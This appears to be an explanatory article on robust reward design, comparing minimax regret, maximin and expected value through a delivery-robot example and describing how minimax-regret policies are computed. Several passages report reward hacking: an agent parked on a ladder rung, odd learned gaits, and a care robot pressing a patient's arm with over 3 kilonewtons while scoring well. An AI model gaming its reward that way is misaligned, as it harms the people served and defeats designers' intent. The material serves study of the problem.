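# Minimax regret and robust reward design when designers are unsure of their own utility

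## Reward functions as incomplete statements of what a designer wants

Robust reward design is the study of how to give an artificial agent a goal when its designer cannot put that goal exactly into numbers. It belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person writes the reward function, or a computer fits it to people's judgements. If the function leaves out something the designer cares about, the agent may score well in a way the designer would never have accepted, which researchers call reward hacking. Robust methods start from a range of possible reward functions instead of a single one. Minimax regret, for example, compares each option with the best available option under every reward function in the range, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

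### Markov decision processes, policies and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution ρ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

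For example, a delivery robot at a depot has to choose once between following the pavement, which takes two steps before the customer's door, and cutting across a lawn, which takes one. After the delivery it switches off and collects no more points. The designer gives 10 points for reaching the door, w points for a step on the lawn and zero for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does, possibly at random, in each state. The robot has two policies that involve no chance, pavement and lawn, and any number of mixtures of them. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

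m(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

In the delivery example the discounted visits are these:

| State | Pavement policy | Lawn policy |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 1 |
| First stretch of pavement | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second stretch of pavement | 0.81 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.9 |
| Customer's door | 0.729 | 0.81 |

The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, which equals the sum of reward times occupancy over all state-action pairs. So the pavement policy has value 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, and the lawn policy has value 8.1 + 0.9w. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this convention. Some textbooks, including *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), multiply the occupancies by 1 − γ so that they add up to one. This rescales every value by the same factor and does not change the ranking of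 policies.

The point of the change of variables is that value is a complicated function of a policy's probabilities but a linear function of its occupancies. The possible occupancy measures are also easy to describe. They are never negative, and for every state s they satisfy a bookkeeping condition:

Σ_a m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} T(s′, a′, s) · m(s′, a′)

In words, the visits to a state come from starting there or arriving there from somewhere else. These conditions are linear too, so finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear programme, a standard and tractable optimisation problem. Dividing m(s, a) by the total visits to s recovers the policy from the occupancies. If a robot tosses a fair coin at the depot, its occupancy measure is the average of the two columns, and its value is the average of the two values.

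The lawn is the better route for the robot when w is above −0.9, and the pavement is better when w is below −0.9. The two routes are worth the same at w = −0.9.

### Why rewards are hard to write

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) gives three reasons why designers find the reward function so difficult to specify.

One difficulty is translating preferences into numbers. A designer may want a robot to stay off the grass, but few people could say whether a step on the lawn is worth −0.5 or −2, even though −0.5 sends the robot across the lawn and −2 keeps it on the pavement. Decision analysts have long known that people struggle to quantify how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Many goals also need to be made measurable before they can be weighed. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give the example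 of a designer who wants driving to involve few collisions and comfortable passengers, but may have to settle for measuring peak acceleration and a satisfaction score.

Another reason is the number of values a designer must specify, one for every pair of state and action. One of Regan and Boutilier's test problems, which involves sharing only three units of computing resource between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 state-action pairs. Designers usually describe situations through features, such as "on the lawn" or "at the door", and make the reward a weighted sum of them, so that they only have to choose a few weights. However, differences that no feature captures then cannot affect the reward.

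Designers can also misstate what they want when they confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A state can seem good in itself or because it leads to other good states, and only the first kind of value belongs in the reward function. The agent already adds up future rewards, so a designer who also rewards a state for what it leads to counts that value twice.

Even trained people make this mistake, as *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* shows. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for a small grid world. The agent must avoid hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% of participants submitted functions that failed to encode the task. Most participants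 (83%) set the numbers by ranking how good each condition was to be in, and only 30% remarked on how rewards would accumulate. One participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both, but the best policy under that function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

The task's own measure of success would have worked as a reward, yet 97% of the participants embellished it. Of the functions they wrote, 83% were correct when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when they lay in opposite ones. These percentages come from one toy problem and a one-hour session, so they should not be applied to professional work, although a bigger problem gives a designer more chances to make mistakes.

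A small confusion between means and ends in a reward function can lead an agent to the worst available result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent then passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of M, and returns to the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.19 points per step on average. If the designer instead gives the stepping stone a reward of +1, staying there forever earns 1 point per step under the new function, while going round the loop earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone and loses 1 point per step under the original reward, which is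 the lowest possible average. The example is deliberately sensitive, because the goal is valuable but hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to occupy. The paper also points to the same pattern in an Atari game, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there.

Regan and Boutilier's model deals with imprecise rewards, and they state that it does not cover designers who confuse reward with long-term value. This omission matters for everything built on their approach. Such a designer will give confident but wrong answers to questions about reward, and a method that assumes the answers are correct will rule out the right reward function.

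### True reward, proxy reward and reward set

The true reward, or true utility, is the function that would express what the designer wants, and nobody has written it down in full. The proxy reward is the function the designer writes, or fits to data, and gives to the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, illustrate the difference with a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Its proxy might count the unit tests passed, come from a model of human ratings, or combine the two, and a capable agent picks the policy that maximises it. They note that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective once they see the trouble. But for far more capable agents, they prove that, under certain conditions, maximising a fixed reward on outcomes ends in catastrophe.

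Designers mostly find their proxies by trial and error. Of the 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had done so for their latest reward function. Language models now do some of this work, but the resulting rewards can still differ from what the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model proposes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters, two of the paper's authors, found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study is small, with only two raters, but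 the problem in the care task is clear without a larger panel.

The reward set is the set of reward functions that could be the true one, given what the designer has established so far. Regan and Boutilier call it the feasible reward set, a name still used in work such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). Its limits can come from bounds that the designer or an expert states at the outset, from answers to questions, or from inferring which rewards would explain people's observed behavior. In Shi and Knox's method, the designer compares two hypothetical sequences of events, and each answer rules out the reward weights inconsistent with it.

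For the delivery robot, suppose the designer is sure only that w lies between −2 and 0, so the reward set is that interval. If the designer then says that they prefer the pavement trip to the lawn trip, that answer rules out every w above −0.9. The remaining set still contains infinitely many reward functions, but they all favour the same route, so the designer doesn't need to narrow w further. The true reward is in the set only if the bounds and the designer's answer are correct.

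### A cautious policy or a single reward

A reward set can enter the problem at two different places, and the results later on depend heavily on which one is meant.

In Regan and Boutilier's version, the agent, or the software that plans for it, is given the reward set and looks for a policy that does tolerably well whichever member is true. The designer's uncertainty therefore affects what the agent does. Before the designer answers any questions, the robot has a range for w, from −2 to 0, and it can choose the pavement, the lawn or a coin toss.

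In the other version, the designer is still unsure but gives the agent only one reward function. The agent treats that function as final and plays its best response, the policy that scores highest on it. In occupancy terms, the best responses to a reward r are the measures m that maximise Σ r(s, a) · m(s, a). The designer must choose r so that the agent's best response does well by what the designer really wants. Users of ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms are in this position, whether or not they think of it that way, because these algorithms take one number per step as the reward.

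Wu and colleagues treat reward design as a game between a leader, who moves first by setting the reward, and a follower, who responds. Their example is a teacher writing a grading policy. Students may skip the homework and cram the night before if only the final exam counts, but counting homework and attendance too gives them a reason to work through the term. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI alignment in the same way, with the reward designer as leader and the learning agent as follower. In Wu and colleagues' model, however, the leader fully knows their own goal and is unsure about the follower. A designer who is unsure of their own utility faces the same kind of game, but with uncertainty about the leader's goal instead.

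A single reward gives the designer much less precise control. The robot always crosses the lawn if w is above −0.9 and always takes the pavement if w is below it, so moving w from −0.89 to −0.91 switches the route completely. The designer cannot count on getting the coin toss, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy without randomness. At exactly −0.9 both routes are optimal, and what the designer gets depends on how the robot breaks the tie.

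### Two ways to leave something out

So far the designer has known about the lawn but been unsure what it is worth. Now suppose a builder has poured fresh concrete beside the depot, and the shortest way to the door runs across it. The designer never thought about wet concrete, and the test streets had none.

The robot's vision system may recognise wet concrete as a separate category. The reward function then has an unweighted omission, meaning that it includes wet concrete as a feature but the designer never specified the weight. The software will probably treat the missing weight as zero. A set of reward functions that allows for the missing weight includes some that penalise stepping on wet concrete heavily and others that hardly penalise it.

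The vision system may instead have categories only for pavement, lawn and doorway, and classify the slab of wet concrete as pavement. Every function in the reward set then gives wet concrete the same score as dry pavement, whatever the weights. This is an unrepresented omission, something the designer cares about that no reward in the set can express, so the true reward lies outside the set.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a similar story, in which an engineer plans for grass and dirt but the robot meets lava. Their method infers the intended reward from the written one, and they say it should not be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates. They add that if the robot in their test world, Lavaland, saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values would be unlikely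 to capture what the designer wants.

A set of reward functions can represent something the designer never labelled. If the reward works directly on camera readings, and wet concrete looks different enough from pavement, some weightings of those readings will penalise the slab even though nobody thought of concrete. The omission is represented if at least one function in the set scores the slab as the designer would.

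A designer who admits to being unsure can give the agent the set of possible rewards, or use that set to choose one reward for the agent to maximise. Does either approach stop the agent from exploiting what the designer left out?

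## Three rules for acting on an uncertain reward

An agent with a reward set must still choose one policy, and the set alone does not determine which. Decision theorists have studied such choices since the 1950s. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares several rules by the axioms they satisfy. In that literature, the person choosing usually knows what they want but is unsure about the state of the world. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies one of these rules to software that chooses among known options when its user's utility function is uncertain.

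Suppose the delivery robot can recognise wet concrete, but the designer never gave it a weight. To keep things small, let the reward set contain only two functions. Under reward 1 driving on the slab does not matter, and under reward 2 it is costly. The robot can drive straight across (A), take a longer route that clips a corner of the slab (B) or stay at the depot (C). The values, in round numbers, are:

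| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: straight across | 10 | −20 |
| B: clip the corner | 7 | −1 |
| C: stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

Let R be the reward set, and write r · m for the value of a policy with occupancy measure m under reward r. The expected-value rule needs a probability P(r) for each reward. It picks the policy that achieves

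max_m Σ_r P(r) · (r · m)

If reward 2 has probability 0.1, the expected values of A, B and C are 7, 6.2 and 0, so the rule picks A. It switches to B once the probability of reward 2 passes 3/22, or about 0.14, and to C once it passes 7/8.

Maximin uses no probabilities. It looks at each policy's lowest value and picks the policy for which this is highest:

max_m min_{r∈R} r · m

The lowest values are −20, −1 and 0, so maximin picks C. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule for cases where nobody can supply a prior, a probability for each possibility before any evidence.

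The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 that losses should count relative to what was achievable. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for a given reward, so in symbols minimax regret is:

Regret(m, r) = max_{m′} r · m′ − r · m

min_m max_{r∈R} Regret(m, r)

| Policy | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
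| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule picks B. Regan and Boutilier write that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it, and in a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) shows that subtracting each column's best value from every entry in that column and then applying maximin gives the minimax-regret choice. Maximin and minimax regret therefore agree when the best achievable value is the same under every reward, and can disagree when it varies.

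### Why expected value needs only the mean reward

A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the average of its values is its value under the average reward:

Σ_r P(r) · (r · m) = (Σ_r P(r) · r) · m = r̄ · m

A planner can therefore average the reward functions at each state-action pair and then solve an ordinary Markov decision process with the mean reward r̄. In the earlier choice between lawn and pavement, a designer might think every lawn weight between −2 and 0 is equally likely. The mean is −1, so the robot takes the pavement, as it would if the designer were certain that the weight was −1.

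This simplifies computation, but it also means that uncertainty alone does not make an expected-value agent careful. If a step on wet concrete is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5, the mean weight is zero, and the robot drives across as if the designer had left the weight at its default. It avoids the slab only if the mean weight is negative. The equivalence assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward before acting. If it can ask the designer first, the spread of possible weights also matters, because an answer could change the best route.

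Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that minimising expected regret ranks options in the same order as maximising expected utility. This is because a policy's expected regret is the average best achievable value, which is the same for every policy, minus the policy's own expected value. Minimax regret differs from maximising expected value only because it uses the worst case over rewards instead of the average.

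### Randomising between policies

The robot can lower its largest regret below 3 by choosing randomly between A and B. If it chooses A with probability p, its regret is 3(1 − p) under reward 1 and 1 + 19p under reward 2. Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at p = 1/11, where both are 30/11, or about 2.73.

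To check that no other mixture does better, suppose an adversary picks reward 2 with probability 3/22. The expected regret is then 20 × 3/22 = 30/11 for A, also 30/11 for B, and about 8.6 for C. Every mixture of the three therefore has an expected regret of at least 30/11, so no mixture can keep its regret below 30/11 under both rewards.

A Bayesian, who maximises expected value under a prior, is indifferent between A and B when the prior gives reward 2 a probability of 3/22, the same probability the adversary uses. More generally, under suitable conditions, a minimax-regret choice also maximises expected value under a worst-case prior. However, this prior does not determine the minimax-regret mixture, because A, B and every mixture of them have the same expected value under it.

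Randomising never achieves a higher expected value than the best single option, because the expected value of a mixture is the average of its options' values. It can sometimes raise the worst-case value, which maximin maximises, but not in this example, where any chance of playing A or B makes the value under reward 2 negative.

The regret of 30/11 is an average over coin tosses. On one trip in eleven the robot drives straight across the slab, and if reward 2 is true, that trip ends 20 points worse than staying at the depot. A designer planning for one slab and one trip may reasonably prefer plain B, whose regret cannot exceed 3.

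### Zero points and units

Some changes to a reward function don't affect how it ranks policies, and arguably they shouldn't affect a good rule's choice either. The next table shows what happens to each rule's choice under two such changes, and when the robot gains a fourth option. It leaves out randomising and keeps the probability of reward 2 at 0.1.

| Change to the example | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
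|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Subtract 30 from every value under reward 1 | A | A | B |
| Multiply every value under reward 2 by 20 | B | C | C |
| Add option D, worth −50 and 20 | A | C | C |

In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the agent has no reason to act differently. But lowering all the values under reward 1 by 30 makes them −20, −23 and −30, and maximin switches from C to A, the policy it previously ranked last. Regret does not change, because the best value under reward 1 also falls by 30. The policies' expected values all fall by an equal amount, so their ranking does not change.

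After the shift, no policy does worse under reward 2 than under reward 1, so maximin maximises reward 1 and ignores the concrete. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) studies an extreme case where every possible payoff in the "bad" states is lower than every possible payoff in the "good" ones. Maximin then depends only on the bad states whenever there are any. The paper shows that Milnor's axioms for maximin cannot justify this, because a rule that depends only on the good states satisfies the same axioms. The axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of payoffs overlap and one more condition holds.

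Decision theorists call this weakness a failure of the independence axiom. Suppose the robot follows its chosen policy only if a coin lands heads, and on tails runs an errand worth −30 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2. The errand is the same whichever policy the robot chose, but mixing it in gives each policy exactly half its shifted values, so maximin again switches to A. Gulko and Leung list independence among the axioms that minimax regret satisfies and maximin does not, provided the errand is added to every option on the menu.

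A designer can repair maximin by choosing one outcome to score 0 under every candidate reward. In the original table, that outcome is staying at the depot. Maximin's choice of C then reflects a clear rule that the robot leaves only if every candidate reward rates the trip at least as highly as doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the zero in a similar way, by scoring each candidate reward relative to chosen reference features.

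The choice under minimax regret can depend on the units of each reward. Multiplying reward 2 by 20 preserves its ranking of the three policies but raises their regrets under it to 400, 20 and 0. The largest regrets become 400, 20 and 10, so the rule picks C, as it does for any factor above 10. The expected-value choice also changes, from A to B, because multiplying a reward by 20 has the same effect on the choice as making it 20 times as probable relative to the other reward. Maximin still picks C here, but a change of units can alter its choice in other tables.

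The problem is more serious for uncertain rewards than for uncertain facts. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain has one utility function, so a point is worth the same whether or not it rains. Two candidate reward functions share a unit only if something sets a common scale. In the lawn example, every candidate gave 10 points for a delivery, so it made sense to ask whether a step on the grass was worth −0.5 or −2. Two rewards fitted to different people's judgements may have no such common scale. Puppe and Schlag point out that minimax regret uses only differences within a state but still requires comparisons across states. A designer could rescale each reward so that its best policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0, but the unit would then depend on which policies are available.

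### Dependence on the menu

The fourth option, D, has the robot tear up the parcel and cover the slab with the packaging. This is worth −50 under reward 1 and 20 under reward 2, which values dry, undamaged concrete far above a delivery. D's largest regret is 60, so minimax regret does not select it. But D raises the best achievable value under reward 2 from 0 to 20, so every other policy's regret under that reward rises by 20. The largest regrets of A, B and C become 40, 21 and 20, and minimax regret selects C, narrowly ahead of B.

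The statistician Herman Chernoff called this kind of reversal a very serious objection to minimax regret in 1954. Most people who share this view appeal to an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when a third becomes available. Expected value and maximin satisfy it. Halpern and Leung give an example with a robot that has dropped a box of 1,000 cupcakes down the stairs and broken either one or ten. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999 in the same two cases, and going back for a new batch is worth 0 in both. Minimax regret selects checking. If the robot gains an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, the rule selects carrying on instead, even though the new option is a poor choice.

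*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this failure as very widespread under minimax regret, so no single ranking can represent the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that representing it requires a choice function, which lists the selected options separately for each menu.

Randomising reduces the problem in the example with D but does not remove it. When D is available, a robot that can randomise plays D with probability 3/13 and B otherwise, which gives a largest regret of about 16.2. D is then no longer irrelevant, because the robot chooses it, and so destroys the parcel, on almost a quarter of its trips. If D is instead worth −50 and 1, the robot never plays it, but adding D still halves the probability that the robot drives straight across, from 1/11 to 1/22.

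In reward design, this problem is most worrying when a candidate reward gives a high score to something the designer would consider worthless. A policy that exploits that reward scores so well under it that every sensible policy has large regret there, and the mistaken candidate can dominate the choice. Minimax regret doesn't protect against this because it treats every reward in the set equally.

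One reply from defenders of the rule is that this dependence has limits. In the axioms for minimax regret that Gulko and Leung take from the economist Jörg Stoye, adding an option can affect the ranking of the others only if it is strictly better than all of them in at least one state. Someone deciding how to spend $10 on lottery tickets can therefore ignore the option of burning the money. D matters because it shows that much more was achievable under reward 2. The two sides disagree about whether this should affect the choice between B and C, whose own values have not changed.

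Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that violating the axiom matters only if it leads to worse outcomes. A unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning no available option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that consistency axioms cannot settle such questions without considering context. This is a good defence of each individual choice, but it is less reassuring to a designer who finds that adding one bizarre action to a simulator changes the robot's ordinary route.

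Another reply is that every rule for complete ignorance must violate some attractive condition. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) proves that no such rule can satisfy five of these conditions at once. They include independence of irrelevant alternatives and strong dominance, which requires a strict preference for any option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one. Maximin and minimax regret both violate strong dominance. For example, maximin ranks C equally with a policy worth 5 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, although that policy is clearly better.

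Giving every reward an equal probability satisfies strong dominance but makes the choice depend on how the designer lists the possibilities. With the original two rewards, this rule selects B. If the designer splits reward 2 into eight nearly identical versions, it selects C, because eight of the nine equally likely rewards now penalise driving on the slab. Such duplicates do not change what maximin and minimax regret select. Gustafsson's result concerns ignorance, so it does not count against expected value when the designer has real grounds for the probabilities.

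Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of the axiom as a way to identify ambiguity, not as an objection. Ambiguity is uncertainty that a person does not reduce to a single probability distribution. The menu also causes a problem over time, because an agent that acts in steps loses options as it goes. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that such an agent can reverse its own plans if it measures regret only against what is still possible. Keeping lost opportunities on the menu prevents this if the agent learns nothing new along the way. If it does learn, its beliefs must also meet an extra condition. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a form of minimax regret that remains consistent over time.

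### When each rule makes sense

Maximizing expected value is the best rule when the probabilities are credible. At a probability of 0.1 for reward 2, A has an expected regret of 2 and B of 2.8, so a designer who repeatedly chose B for its guarantee would lose 0.8 points per decision on average. But credible probabilities over utility functions are hard to obtain. Boutilier and colleagues argue that sensible priors are difficult to build for a broad class of users, whereas bounds on utility are often easier to obtain and maintain. Manski adds that statisticians have not agreed on a default prior for people who lack one. In the example, changing the probability from 0.13 to 0.14 changes the robot's route, and few designers could justify choosing one of those values over the other.

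Maximin suits a designer who has a trustworthy zero point and must not fall below it. But it can give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. By choosing C, the robot gives up 7 points under reward 1 to avoid losing 1 point under reward 2. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and objected that it can make evidence useless. Manski confirms this for medical trials, where maximin selects a treatment without regard to the trial data. In common trials with balanced groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result, but Manski also reports a case in which it ignores the data entirely.

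Minimax regret bounds the loss from not knowing the true reward. As Regan and Boutilier put it, if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is true. For B, δ is 3. The same bound applies to the average loss under any prior on those rewards. Boutilier and colleagues report that clients of automated purchasing systems wanted this kind of assurance, because a good average result meant little to someone whose own result was poor.

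However, minimax regret only limits how far a policy falls short of the best available one under each candidate reward, so a low-regret policy can still do great harm if every available policy does. When the candidate rewards share a unit and nobody can defend a prior, minimax regret seems the most reasonable default of the three rules. A designer who considers some outcomes unacceptable also needs to set a minimum acceptable value.

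### The percentile criterion and other compromises

Regan and Boutilier describe a compromise by Delage and Mannor, who use a prior but ignore the worst part of it. The designer picks a small probability ε, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest value y that it reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

max_{m, y} y such that P(r · m ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose again that reward 2 has probability 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the planner may disregard reward 2, so it picks A, which reaches 10 with probability 0.9. With ε = 0.05, it must take reward 2 into account, so it picks C, as maximin does. It never picks B, whatever the value of ε. The switch between A and C is more gradual when the prior is spread over many rewards, and the criterion is usually less pessimistic than maximin. But Regan and Boutilier object that it is not fully Bayesian and does not provide bounds on performance. It can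 also ignore a severe penalty that the designer considers unlikely. In the example with ε = 0.1, the planner would still choose A if A's value under reward 2 were −2,000.

Minimax expected regret instead takes a range of priors and minimises the largest expected regret over that range. If the probability of reward 2 lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the largest expected regrets of A, B and C are 4, 2.9 and 9.5, so the rule picks B. If the designer can rule out probabilities above 0.1, A's largest expected regret falls to 2 and the rule picks A. With a single prior, this is the expected-value rule, and with every possible prior it is ordinary minimax regret. Distributionally robust regret, which researchers have used in language-model training, also takes the worst case over a set of distributions. Halpern and Leung generalise minimax expected regret by giving each prior a weight and lowering the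 weights of priors that fit new observations badly. If the observations come from a stable source, the agent's choices gradually approach those of an expected-value maximiser.

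## How a minimax-regret policy is computed

With three policies and two candidate rewards, a designer can find the minimax-regret policy from a small table. Most problems have infinitely many of both, so the designer can't write out the full table. Regan and Boutilier showed in 2009 how to find the policy by working with occupancy measures and generating only the entries needed to find it.

### The problem over occupancy measures

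Let f be the occupancy measure of the policy the agent will follow, and g that of a rival policy. Suppose also that the reward set R is a bounded polytope, a region with flat sides that linear inequalities define. A range such as "between −2 and 0" has this form. So does the answer "I prefer the pavement trip to the lawn trip", because the value of a trip is linear in the reward. The problem is then:

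min_f max_g max_{r∈R} r · g − r · f

An imaginary adversary sees f, picks the reward under which f falls furthest short, and names the best policy for that reward. The same problem can be written as a search for the smallest guarantee δ:

minimise δ subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every r in R

Each constraint is linear in f and δ, so this is a linear programme with infinitely many constraints. Most are redundant. For a given reward, only the constraint for its best policy g matters. The regret of a fixed f is also a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the polytope. There are still too many constraints to list. If a problem has ten states and five actions, and each of its 50 rewards has a separate upper and lower bound, the polytope has 2^50 corners, or about 10^15.

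The delivery robot's choice between lawn and pavement has only two corners, w = −2 and w = 0. If the robot crosses the lawn with probability p, its regret is 0.81(1 − p) at w = 0 and 0.99p at w = −2. The two regrets are equal at p = 0.45, which gives a minimax regret of about 0.45 points.

### Why planning one stage at a time fails

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve a Markov decision process, finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. Regan and Boutilier rejected the obvious adaptation for minimax regret, which lets the adversary pick the worst reward separately at each stage, because it gives the adversary too much power.

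Suppose the robot makes two deliveries. The example ignores discounting between the trips and leaves out randomising to keep the sums short. The lawn weight w is unknown but the same on both trips.

| Plan | Largest regret if w is the same on both trips | Largest regret if w can change between trips |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement twice | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Lawn twice | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| One of each | 0.99 | 1.80 |

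Taking one route of each kind is a good hedge because, whatever w is, only one of the trips can be a mistake. Planning by stages lets the adversary change w between trips and so make both of them mistakes. This method therefore selects the pavement twice, with a regret of 1.62, and misses a plan with a regret of 0.99.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show more exactly where the difficulty lies. They study problems in which the agent eventually reaches a goal, and both costs and transitions may be uncertain. When the model is known, regret does break down by stages:

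reg(s, π) = Σ_a π(s, a) · [gap(s, a) + Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) · reg(s′, π)]

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and gap(s, a) is the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. The gap depends on the best achievable values in later states, which depend on the rewards there. If the adversary chooses a new model at every step, it can combine gaps from models that cannot all be true, and the calculation overstates the regret.

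As a compromise, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. They also argued that planning by stages is exact when the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the rest. They have since attached a corrigendum describing an error in the paper. The 2026 hardness results below make an efficient exact method unlikely even when the uncertainty is independent in this way.

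### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier keep the reward consistent over time by solving the large linear programme directly, adding constraints only as they are needed. The general technique is called Benders' decomposition, and it repeats four steps:

1. Solve the linear programme with only the constraints collected so far. This is the master problem, and it gives a policy f and a provisional guarantee δ.
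2. Find the reward r in R under which f has the largest regret, together with the best policy g for that reward. This is the subproblem.
3. If this regret equals δ, stop. No missing constraint is violated, so f is the minimax-regret policy.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint r · g − r · f ≤ δ for the new pair and return to step 1.

In the robot example, suppose the procedure starts with the pavement as f and δ = 0. The most damaging reward has w = 0, where the lawn is better by 0.81, so the planner adds the constraint 0.81(1 − p) ≤ δ. Solving the master problem now gives the lawn, with δ still zero. The most damaging reward for the lawn has w = −2, with a regret of 0.99, so the planner adds 0.99p ≤ δ. With both constraints, the master problem gives p = 0.45 and δ = 0.4455. The subproblem finds no larger regret, so the procedure stops.

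The planner can also stop early and still know how good its policy is. δ is never above the true minimax regret, because the master problem considers only some of the adversary's options. The subproblem considers all of them, so it gives the current policy's maximum regret. In tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between these two values shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

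If the reward set is a short list of functions, the transitions are known and the agent may randomise, a single linear programme is enough. The planner finds the best value under each reward, writes one constraint per reward and solves the programme.

### The subproblem and its approximation

The master problem is only slightly harder to solve than an ordinary Markov decision process. The subproblem takes almost all the computing time. In it, both the reward and the rival policy are unknown, and the objective multiplies them together. Maximin avoids this product of unknowns because, for a fixed policy, the worst reward is the one that minimises r · f, which is linear in r.

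Regan and Boutilier rewrite the subproblem as a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, I(s, a) is 1 if the rival policy takes that action and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. V(s) is the rival's value from state s, and Q(s, a) is its value if it takes a first. The programme maximises the rival's value from the starting states minus r · f, subject to:

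V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a) · (1 − I(s, a))

If I(s, a) is 1, the two inequalities force V(s) to equal Q(s, a). If it is 0, the constant M(s, a) is large enough to make the second inequality irrelevant. This reformulation removes the product of two unknowns but adds one binary variable per state-action pair. Computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier found the exact method feasible only for small problems.

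Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing the minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every problem unless P = NP.

Regan and Boutilier tested an approximation that lets each I(s, a) take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the subproblem into a linear programme. The resulting V can be too high because it may include part of the constant M. However, the reward found still belongs to R, so the planner can solve an ordinary Markov decision process for that reward and add a valid constraint. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. The error in a given policy's largest regret did not grow with the size of the problem. On the server problem with 900 state-action pairs, each minimax computation took under three seconds.

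These errors can only understate the regret, making a policy look safer than it is, because the approximation may miss the most damaging reward. A designer who wants to rely on the guarantee should solve the exact subproblem at least once, for the final policy.

### Nondominated policies
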